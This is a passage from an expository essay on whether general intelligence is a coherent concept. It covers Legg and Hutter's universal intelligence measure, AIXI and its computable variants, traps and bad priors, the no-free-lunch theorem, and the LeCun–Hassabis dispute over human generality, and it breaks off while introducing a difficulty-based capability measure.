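Legg and Hutter conclude that a simple learning agent has higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level and did nothing else. The simple agent keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but unlike Deep Blue, it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments.

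They argue this without calculating either score, but some invented numbers show how the weights work. Suppose there are only two environments, a simple game with K = 10 and chess with K = 30. (A real description of chess would surely need more than 30 bits, which would make its weight even smaller.)

| | Weight | Table learner's value | Deep Blue's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game | 1/1,024 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
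| Chess | about 1/1,000,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.000586 | 0.000488 |

The table learner's small lead in the simple game adds about 100,000 times as much to the score as perfect chess does. Great strength at one task therefore doesn't make an agent general, and an agent can be fairly general without being strong at anything. Complex environments can still matter in total because there are so many of them, but mastering a single one adds almost nothing to the score.

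The table learner also does badly at some simple games. One game rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did in the previous round. The best strategy is to alternate, but the table learner can't discover it because its table doesn't record previous actions. An agent that keeps statistics on the last two rounds can. In another game, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or spend one round climbing for no reward and then get sixteen times the resting reward for sliding down. Apart from lucky random moves, only an agent that looks two rounds ahead climbs. Each improvement raises the universal intelligence score. But the score is an average, so a good one doesn't guarantee the success at every easy task that bounded generality requires.

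The measure can also rank agents in ways that people would not expect. Legg and Hutter doubt that humans would do especially well, since much of the brain specializes in handling information from human senses. They leave this question to experiments.

### AIXI and the price of searching for a program

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined before he and Legg proposed the measure. AIXI begins with all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. After each round it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to environments in which the latest observation was more probable and less to the others. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

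*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when the environments have these weights, though it doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

This is far weaker than success at every task. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads permanently to either "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or "hell", where it is always 0. A mirror-image environment swaps the effects of the two actions. Before its first action, an agent has no evidence about which of the two environments it is in, and either action leads to hell in one of them. Other environments give no reward whatever the agent does, so even AIXI can't get the full reward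 everywhere.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K. If a 10,000-bit program could, a slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings and print the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. But that longer program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Programs can approximate AIXI's choice of action and eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can be sure when they have.

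Hutter describes a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per turn. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will lead to. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before the first turn, it checks every possible proof up to a certain length and keeps the programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate their reward.
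2. On every turn, it runs all the programs it kept.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

By this standard, AIXItl is at least as good as every program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The computation per turn is proportional to 2^l · t. If l is 100 bits, about as much as twelve characters of text, there are about 10³⁰ possible programs. A computer that carries out a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years for each turn even if every program took just one step. Checking the proofs takes even more computation, on the order of p² · 2^p steps for proofs of up to p bits, because proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about.

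The factor 2^l arises because the best program isn't known in advance. If it were, running it would take only t steps per turn. AIXItl matches its performance by trying every candidate program, which Hutter compares to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually writes Shakespeare. Smarter search methods could reduce the computation, but Hutter expects that removing the factor without giving up universality will be very difficult.

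### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Legg and Hutter's measure deliberately ignores how much computation an agent uses. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them, and if they are not, it would be odd to deny that a new and vastly more powerful kind of machine was intelligent just because it used a lot of computation. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. They accept that even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

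Pei Wang, by contrast, includes scarcity in his definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) cites a survey in which 56 percent of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share among the nine definitions offered. The survey shows how researchers use the word, but it doesn't settle which definition is more useful.

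Wang's definition requires an agent to cope with limits, and a rat and a person could both meet that requirement. The rat is a good argument against dividing an agent's performance by the size of its brain, but Wang's definition doesn't do this.

The claim that limits are superfluous is less convincing, because the model leaves them out even when the agent is real. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits for as long as the agent needs to answer. The clerk who multiplies by the school method and the adder who needs thirty years for a ten-digit product would therefore get the same score on multiplication. Hutter's own discussion of encryption illustrates the problem. Breaking RSA, a widely used cipher, requires factoring a very large number. This is easy for AIXI, because the method takes only a few bits to describe and AIXI has unlimited time to carry it out. On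 a real computer, the difficulty is the time that factoring takes.

Hutter considers the separation of data from computation a key insight because it let him state a clean theory of how much an agent can learn from limited experience. That seems right, and Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency matters for building AI. But a high score on their measure is weak evidence of what an agent can do by a deadline, so a claim about practical ability must also specify how much time and computation the agent has.

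### Traps and the cost of finding out

Unlimited computation doesn't give an agent information it has no way of getting. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. After a few rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But if the player says yes in round 13, the questioner shoots them. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

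Legg and Hutter conclude that the most intelligent choice isn't always the most successful one. If an armed questioner rewards an agent for answering "yes" in the first twelve rounds but shoots it for the same answer in round 13, the first twelve rounds also fit the simpler rule that "yes" is always rewarded. An agent that prefers simple explanations will therefore answer "yes" again and be shot, unless it already knows something about armed questioners.

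A trap is a situation with very low reward and no way out, so a mistake that leads into one is permanent. In ordinary learning problems, an agent can fail and try again. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes that an agent can always get from any situation to any other.

Traps also make it hard to define good learning. An agent that starts out ignorant can't match one that knew the environment all along, so theorists often ask only that its expected future reward eventually approach the best possible from wherever it has ended up. They call an agent that meets this standard asymptotically optimal. As *AIXIjs* (2017) points out, every agent in a trap meets it, because nothing the agent does makes any difference. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore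 the traps, since one of them might contain a large reward.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that the environment offers no way of getting nearly the maximum reward forever. They prove that, for any event, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense will, with probability 1, either cause the event or permanently lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated.

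AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, because it stops exploring once exploration no longer seems worthwhile. This can save it from some traps, but it can also keep it from ever discovering a better option. More intelligence doesn't remove this dilemma, because an agent can learn the results of some actions only by taking them.

Animals mostly avoid the dilemma through reflexes, and humans through years of protected childhood. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out and then stops for good, before it has learned to recharge. Such a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, and they prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is modest and depends on the mentor knowing the dangers.

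### A badly chosen reference machine

The weights 2^(−K) depend on the reference machine. This hardly matters for prediction, because a different machine adds at most a constant number of errors. A predictor sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so the evidence eventually outweighs poor initial weights. Leike and Hutter show that poor initial weights can have a lasting effect on an agent, because it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

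They begin with any computable policy, for example "always press the left button". Then they construct an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. Finally, they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and therefore a very large weight.

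Suppose this threatening environment gets about 99 percent of the weight and the usual mixture gets 1 percent. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, even if the usual mixture would give the maximum reward of 1. AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Following the policy never produces evidence against the threat, because the threatening environment and the usual mixture differ only after AIXI departs from the policy.

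In one of their examples, the task is to predict binary digits, and the policy gets every third digit right. AIXI sticks to it and earns a third of the possible reward, whereas random guessing would earn half. (An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes, because no threat about the future affects it.)

Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different one. They also conclude that, for a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

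These are worst cases, and Leike and Hutter call the machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that the choice of reference machine can change how agents rank, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. However, it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require that it run programs written for an ordinary machine with only a few extra bits, but the machine in the example above needs only about seven. One could also require that an ordinary machine run its programs with only a few extra bits, but then the answer depends on which machine counts as ordinary.

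Extra exploration would let the agent recover from its bad start, but it would also expose the agent to the traps again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors as a reason why AIXI can fail to learn to act optimally. A universal intelligence score therefore depends on what is chosen to count as simple. That choice probably matters little when comparing Deep Blue with a good general learner, but it means the score can't be treated as absolute.

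### Powerful learners cannot be simple

Since AIXI fits into a few lines of mathematics, one might hope for an equally short program that is almost as good. Legg's work on prediction limits this hope. He proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, then

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. For example, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long or longer.

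The reason is the program q from the start of this section, which prints the opposite of whatever p predicts. It consists of p and a few extra instructions, so it is only slightly longer than p. If p were much shorter than n bits, q would be too, and its sequence would be one of those p is supposed to learn, but p gets every digit of it wrong.

A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, however complicated its beginning. But a simple predictor can't learn every sequence up to a high complexity. Legg also showed that a long enough predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and that it doesn't have to be much longer than n bits.

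The theorem applies even with unlimited time and data, so a powerful computable learner needs a good deal of built-in information, however fast it runs. Agents face a similar limit. Lattimore and Hutter, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), proved that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

### Recent criticism and the choice of environments

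Chen objects that defining intelligence as success across environments is too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and some viruses infect several species, but few people would call either intelligent. This is a fair criticism of loose talk about adaptation, but it is weaker against a measure that comes in degrees and averages over all computable environments, since there is no reason to expect a virus to do well in most of them.

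Chen also argues that the definition undervalues planning and that judging agents by reward favors greedy ones. The playground slide is a counterexample to both claims, because a greedy agent stays at the bottom and scores lower than one that plans ahead.

Chen's point about comparing people with machines is stronger. A program that plays a puzzle game may have no aim except a high score, while a person may give up some points to have more fun. The person's lower score would then reflect a different goal, not less intelligence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes one of the restrictions behind this problem by letting AIXI pursue many goals other than maximizing a sum of rewards. An agent could then have preferences about the whole course of events, but a tester still wouldn't know what a particular person wants.

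Genewein and colleagues discuss two problems with the theory itself, which arise because AIXI isn't computable and so isn't among the environments it considers. AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world or another AIXI that it might meet. They credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with addressing both problems by allowing environments that contain other universal agents.

They also ask whether an average over all computable worlds is the right thing to measure, given that people live in only one of them. Hibbard made this point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He wrote that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because Google's self-driving system already knew a good deal about the Earth and AIXI would start with no knowledge. Genewein and colleagues note that a fairer comparison would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialized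 system might do better on a particular set of tests, although AIXI would eventually do better as the tests became broader.

Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks that people care about now or might care about in the future, but point out that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A softer version would keep every environment and give more weight to those that resemble the actual world. They suggest that in practice this could mean training a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

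## The argument that no finite mind is general

Even AIXI, which has unlimited computation, can't succeed in every environment, and real minds have far less to work with. Some researchers conclude that no real mind is general. Their argument has two premises:

1. A system is general only if it can do, or learn to do, every task.
2. No finite system can do or learn every task.

It follows that no finite system is general, and this includes people.

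The best-known defender of this conclusion is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was until recently chief AI scientist at Meta. He has held the view for years, and *Human ≠ AGI* opens with his remark that human intelligence is "nowhere near general".

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He said "we suck" at chess, for example, because playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory for that.

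Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he called brains "extremely general" because in theory such a system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it amazing that people could invent the game, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

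Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic and that he objected to calling human-level intelligence general, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* (2025). He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is very inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

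The two men disagree less than their tone suggests. Hassabis accepts that real systems specialize, and LeCun accepts that a brain with unlimited resources could compute anything. Hassabis is talking about what would be possible with some finite amount of resources, while LeCun is talking about the resources people actually have.

### The fuller case against human generality

In February 2026, LeCun made the case at length in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They think people mean two different things by calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reject both definitions as circular, because people who use them define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the model of it.

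Proponents of this argument reject the idea that people can train for anything. They cite Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. He is about as good as training can make a human being, yet it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They also mention other animals' abilities, such as echolocation.

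They deny that they confuse general with universal intelligence, because in their view humans have neither. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete, although LeCun had conceded the point in theory two months earlier. Their main reply, which doesn't depend on Turing completeness, is that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

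Goldfeder and colleagues then assess existing definitions of AGI, which they say should describe something achievable, be consistent and allow people to measure progress. They reject definitions that cover every computable task as unachievable, and definitions that cover only human or economically valuable tasks as inconsistent, because a limited set of tasks isn't general. By these tests, no definition of AGI could be both achievable and consistent. The tests assume, without supporting it, that generality requires every task. Anyone who accepts that premise will find the argument convincing.

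They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition, arguing that an agent with finite resources can't perform well in all computable environments. This seems to misread the measure, which gives every agent a score and has no pass mark.

In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to tasks outside the human domain that have "utility". They measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. They leave it to others to define utility, and say they included the word to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks.

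Proponents of this argument expect specialized systems to perform best. Training one system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks share its limited capacity. The program AlphaFold succeeded by specializing in one scientific problem, protein folding, and proponents doubt that a system that also had to handle laundry would do as well on that problem.

This is a reasonable engineering argument, though AlphaFold's success doesn't show that a broader system couldn't match it. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that training on related tasks can help, and that a broad system might match specialized ones by sending each task to a specialized part of itself. Such a system would still cover many tasks, just as a hospital can treat most illnesses even though no single doctor in it can.

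### The no-free-lunch theorem on two smoke detectors

The no-free-lunch theorem is the main mathematical support for the claim that no system can learn everything. In the relevant version, all learners do equally well on unseen cases if every possible problem counts equally. A small example is enough to prove it.

A building has two smoke detectors, A and B, and one alarm. Smoke can reach neither detector, only A, only B or both. The alarm's wiring determines whether it rings (1) or stays silent (0) in each of these four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible wirings. A learner sees what the alarm does in the first three cases and has to predict the fourth.

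Suppose the alarm stayed silent when there was no smoke and rang when smoke reached either detector alone. Two wirings fit these observations:

| Smoke at A | Smoke at B | Rings if at least one detects smoke | Rings if exactly one detects smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 |

The learner has the same evidence in both columns, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for one wiring and wrong for the other. The 16 wirings form eight such pairs, one for each possible set of the first three labels, and the two wirings in a pair differ only in the fourth case. Every learner that follows a fixed rule is therefore right about exactly eight of the 16, even if its rule is to predict the opposite of what the best engineer would. A learner that tosses a coin is right about eight on average.

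The proof works for any number of inputs, because one can pair the functions in the same way for each unseen input. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a version for search and optimization that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

The result depends on giving all 16 wirings equal weight. Suppose that alarms are built sensibly, so that smoke at a second detector never silences an alarm that is already ringing. Only six wirings meet this condition, including the alarm that never rings and the one that always rings. A learner that predicts "it will ring" if it has heard the alarm at least once, and "silent" otherwise, is right about five of these six. A second learner that always predicts the opposite is right about one. On the other ten wirings, the first learner is right about three and the second about seven, so each is right about eight of the 16.

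So one learner can be far better than another in a particular kind of world and do worse only in other kinds. *Human ≠ AGI* quotes a passage from *On the Measure of Intelligence* that makes this point about our universe. The theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, but the laws of physics make some far more common than others. *Human ≠ AGI* also cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks do well partly because physical systems tend to follow simple patterns, such as nearby things affecting each other most.

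LeCun draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he says there can never be a completely general intelligence, because any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. This is right if "tasks" means arbitrary functions. A learner that has to predict 1,000 unseen binary labels will get at least 60 percent right for only about one function in seven billion, which is also the chance of getting at least 600 heads in 1,000 coin tosses.

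But the theorem does not depend on the mind being finite. A mind with infinite memory and unlimited time would be right about the same eight wirings, because it would lack the same evidence. Anyone who lets smoke reach both detectors will find out the answer. Hassabis's claim about enough time, memory "(and data)" is therefore compatible with the theorem, at least for problems small enough that someone can supply all the data.

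Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better. This is a separate argument, and it works only if every task needs its own share. The clerk from the opening section, for example, learned one method of multiplication that works for infinitely many pairs of numbers. Tasks with nothing in common do compete for resources, so the energy argument is strongest for the patternless functions that nobody needs to learn.

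*Human ≠ AGI* suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. It couldn't, because a system that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm. It has the same three labels as any other learner and makes a single prediction about the fourth.

### How many functions a brain could represent

LeCun's other argument is a count. In the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a clip from an interview that *Human ≠ AGI* already quoted in 2020, he considers the nerve that connects an eye to the brain. It has about a million fibers, and he assumes for simplicity that each is either active or inactive. Recognizing something, such as a cat, then means answering yes or no to every possible pattern of activity. A rule that does this is called a Boolean function. The number of such functions grows extremely fast:

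| Fibers | Patterns | Boolean functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

In the clip, LeCun gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), which strengthens his argument.

Suppose, generously, that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that each takes 32 bits to describe. Describing the whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so it has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible states. If each state computes one function of the million fibers, brains can represent at most that many functions. As a fraction of the 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions, this is a decimal that starts with about 10^301,029 zeros.

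LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized". The arithmetic is correct, but it would lead to the same conclusion about anything made of matter. With only 52 fibers, there are more functions than the brain has states. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could represent every function of 265 fibers but not every function of 266. With a million fibers, a mouse, a person and this computer could each represent almost none of the functions. The count therefore doesn't show whether people are more specialized than mice.

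Almost all of these functions also have no pattern. Listing one in full takes 2^1,000,000 answers. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so fewer than one function in 10^30 has a description even 100 bits shorter than the full list. A typical function is a list of random answers, with no hidden law for a better mind to grasp, and nobody could write it down because the universe has too few atoms. An examiner could imitate such a task by tossing a coin for each new picture and recording the result as the correct answer, and nobody would call a student narrow for failing that exam.

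LeCun knows that most of the functions are random. He told Manyika that by any measure of complexity, only a tiny number of things are simple and the rest are random. In the clip he compares the functions to the motions of molecules in a gas, which people can't follow and experience only as heat. He takes this as further evidence that no system can be general. But it also means that nearly all the tasks people fail contain almost nothing to learn.

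Goldfeder and colleagues exclude these tasks from their own goal, because an SAI doesn't have to learn useless functions, and nearly all Boolean functions of a million fibers are useless on any reasonable definition. Counting these tasks as evidence against human generality is inconsistent with leaving them out of the goal for machines. Speed of learning, SAI's measure, has the same problem. If all possible tasks count equally, no learner is faster than any other, so the measure is meaningful only after someone has chosen the tasks.

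### Learnable tasks that people cannot learn

LeCun gives a better example in the same clip, in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently scrambles the order of its million fibers. No information is lost, but signals from neighboring points in the world now arrive far apart in the brain. Nerve cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbors, so LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

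This is only a thought experiment, and he calls it "more like a quasi-mathematical demonstration", but the reasoning is plausible. The task also has a short description, unlike a typical Boolean function. Recording the order of a million fibers takes about 18.5 million bits, roughly the size of a photograph on a phone. A computer with this list could restore the picture by moving each point back to its place. It might even work out the order without the list, since neighboring points in a scene tend to change together. A modest machine could therefore do this task, while a human visual system probably couldn't.

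*Human ≠ AGI* argues that people without computers could not learn to do some things that programs have already done, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing and predicting people's age, sex and smoking habits from images of the retina. LeCun suspects that people have many more gaps of this kind and overlook them because they can't imagine the tasks. He may be right, although the people who built these programs could imagine the tasks well enough to test for them.

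Legg proved that every computable predictor fails completely on some sequence that another program can predict perfectly because it already contains the rule. So no computable learner can learn everything that other learners can. This is a problem for *Human ≠ AGI*, which counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything another agent can learn. That standard excludes humans, but it also excludes any AI that runs on a computer.

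No finite system, therefore, can do or learn every task, whether "every task" means every function or everything that some program can learn. This shows that no finite mind is general only if the argument's other premise is also true, that generality requires being able to do or learn every task.

### Whether a general mind has to do everything

Hassabis distinguishes general from universal intelligence, so he rejects the premise that a general mind must be universal. But he defines generality as the ability to learn anything computable with enough resources, which is a kind of universality. This definition is also too strong if learning means working out a rule from examples, because Legg's proof also applies to brains if they are computable.

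Hassabis could answer that "data" includes instructions. A person with paper can carry out any program that someone else has written, so his claim would then be true, but the program would be the product of someone else's intelligence. His other argument, about chess and the 747, is better evidence of generality. It requires only that people have learned a great deal that evolution didn't prepare them for, not that they can learn everything. But it treats the work of many people over centuries as the achievement of single brains, when no individual could design and build a 747 alone.

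Chen and colleagues drop the requirement of universality. In Johnson's account, they define general intelligence by breadth, or ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth, or strong performance within each area. They note that an octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, but they don't think this makes people less generally intelligent. In passages quoted by the philosophy blog Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but hold that clear cases don't need one. Humans have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it calculates better than any human.

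This fits how people use "general" elsewhere. A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not every kind. Goldfeder and colleagues want a scientific term to be more precise than that, but a definition can state precisely which tasks it covers without covering all of them.

Chen and colleagues don't refute LeCun's position, however. They assume that humans have general intelligence, as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out in a comment on the Daily Nous post. They call the view that nobody has it "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI, which is fair in an essay about whether machines match people.

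Moving from "no mind is perfectly general" to "generality is not a real feature of minds" is also a continuum fallacy, the mistake of denying a difference because there is no sharp line or perfect case. Someone would make the same mistake by concluding that all kitchens are equally dirty because none is perfectly clean. A tiny program that stores a password can beat any superintelligence at naming that password, so no mind is best at everything, but it doesn't follow that human learning is no broader than a chimpanzee's.

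The two-premise argument doesn't itself commit this fallacy, since it concludes only that nobody's generality covers every task. Goldfeder and colleagues go further, claiming that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way" and that people are completely incapable of tasks outside the narrow range that matters for their existence. Their own examples, chess and calculus, count against this. People can do both, though badly by the standards of computers, and neither helped their ancestors survive. In the podcast clip, LeCun himself began a sentence with "We're only slightly more general than" before the interviewer interrupted him. That comparison makes sense only if generality comes in degrees.

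*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, uses game-playing programs to argue that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue played only chess. A later variant of the first program to master Go also played record-breaking chess, and the same algorithm did very well at Atari games. People can play all these games to some extent and can also drive to the shop for milk. The page recommends judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it already knows. It adds that people have designed machines that let them fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales.

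The flying and diving depend on machines, so they are evidence about people with tools and factories, whereas LeCun's chess example is about a person using only a brain. A person with a laptop plays excellent chess. If the chess example excludes laptops, the flying and diving examples should exclude aircraft and submarines.

### Whether "general" only means "human-like"

LeCun can fairly reply that once we give up the demand for every task, somebody has to decide which tasks count, and people nearly always choose the tasks humans do. Hassabis, as Goldfeder and colleagues quote him, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Chen and colleagues start from a very similar definition. The philosopher Daniel Story, in another comment on the Daily Nous post, finds it odd that they then accuse their critics of "an anthropocentric bias" for including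 tasks that require a body. Intelligence tests have the same bias, since their designers include only questions that some people can answer. If "general" is defined this way, calling humans general means little more than that they can do what humans do, and "human-level" would be more accurate.

This is a good objection to the usual definitions of AGI, but a weaker one to generality itself, because some comparisons don't depend on a human list of tasks. If one system can do everything another can and more, it is more general on any list that includes the extra tasks. For example, the Go program's successor can do roughly everything Deep Blue could, and more.

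Neither people nor bats can do everything the other can, so ranking them by generality requires weighting the tasks. Legg and Hutter's weights don't come from what people care about, but they depend on the choice of reference machine. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality and no agreed way to quantify the challenges. So LeCun is right that a bare claim of generality is incomplete. To complete it, someone has to state the class of tasks.

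Much of the argument's appeal comes from leaving that class unstated. "Every task" can mean several things, and the two premises seem true on different readings:

| "Every task" means | Does generality require it? | Can a finite system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| every Boolean function of a million fibers | not in any ordinary sense of the word | no |
| everything that some learner can learn | yes, according to *Human ≠ AGI* | no, if the system is computable |
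| everything that humans can do or learn | roughly, in most definitions of AGI | not one person, but LeCun expects that machines will |

Only the strict definition in the middle row makes both premises true, and it rules out general intelligence in any computable system. The argument fails if general intelligence means the broad competence most people have in mind. LeCun told Manyika there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and added that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

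That part of the dispute is about words. LeCun and Hassabis could settle it by agreeing to call a system "universal" if it can do every task and "broad" if it can do many, and neither would have to change his mind about brains or machines.

They would still disagree about how far human learning extends beyond the tasks that evolution favored. Goldfeder and colleagues see a narrow range with large blind spots, while Hassabis sees a brain that evolved for hunting and learned to do science. Boolean functions can't settle this. It would help more to measure how well and how quickly people learn many structured tasks outside human experience, such as navigating in four dimensions. *Human ≠ AGI* cites *On the Measure of Intelligence* for the claim that people can't really handle four dimensions, which is some evidence for LeCun's side.

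Another open question is whether one broadly trained system can match a collection of specialists with the same resources. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't answer this, because real tasks share much of their structure. Researchers have to build both kinds of system to find out how much structure the tasks share and how much a system gains from it.

The two men also disagree about how to build such a system. Fortune (2026) quoted LeCun in January as saying that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence and that "We need the real world." His new company hopes to train models of the world on video. The Decoder reported later that year that Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years. Both forecasts are about machines that match people across human tasks, so whether they prove right does not depend on what the result is called.

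## Generality as success up to a level of difficulty

A claim of generality can specify the tasks it covers by their difficulty instead of listing what humans happen to do. Bounded generality does this by requiring success only at tasks that need no more than a given amount of resources. A finite mind can therefore be perfectly general in this sense, even if it isn't good at any hard tasks.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, put limits of this kind into a definition long before anyone spoke of AGI. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), they proposed that a machine that stores and rearranges symbols, as a computer does, can have all it needs for "general intelligent action", by which they meant action with the same scope as that of humans. In any real situation, the system can behave in ways that suit its goals and the demands of its surroundings, "within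 some limits of speed and complexity". They knew that such a machine is universal in Turing's sense, but they didn't make unlimited computation part of the definition.

For Newell and Simon, limited resources are also why a problem solver needs intelligence. If it had unlimited resources, it could try every possible solution until it found the right one. A system with "limited processing resources" has to try the promising ones early, so its intelligence lies in choosing well what to do next.

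Pei Wang goes further by defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he responds to Legg and Hutter's objection that resource limits don't belong in a definition. He argues that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. For example, an ordinary algorithm that takes three seconds to solve a problem usually gives the user nothing after two seconds, and nothing extra if they wait four seconds longer than it needs. Wang wants a system that can work to whatever deadline the environment sets and accept tasks for which it has no method.

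He also accepts the odd consequence that once someone has a method for a task and enough resources to run it, the task requires only computation, not intelligence. The clerk who multiplies by the school method is therefore not using intelligence. This may be a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help much in comparing how general two systems are, because they may both adapt to scarce resources while one handles a hundred times as many tasks as the other.

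### Three equally capable locksmiths

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. Suppose an examiner grades locks from 0 to 10 by how much work they take to open. Ana opens every lock up to grade 5 and none above it. Ben opens half of the locks at every grade, because he understands keyed locks but not combination locks. Cleo trained on bank vaults and has never touched a padlock, so she opens every lock above grade 5 and none below it.

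Let ψ(h) be the share of locks of grade h that a locksmith opens. Capability is the area under this success curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

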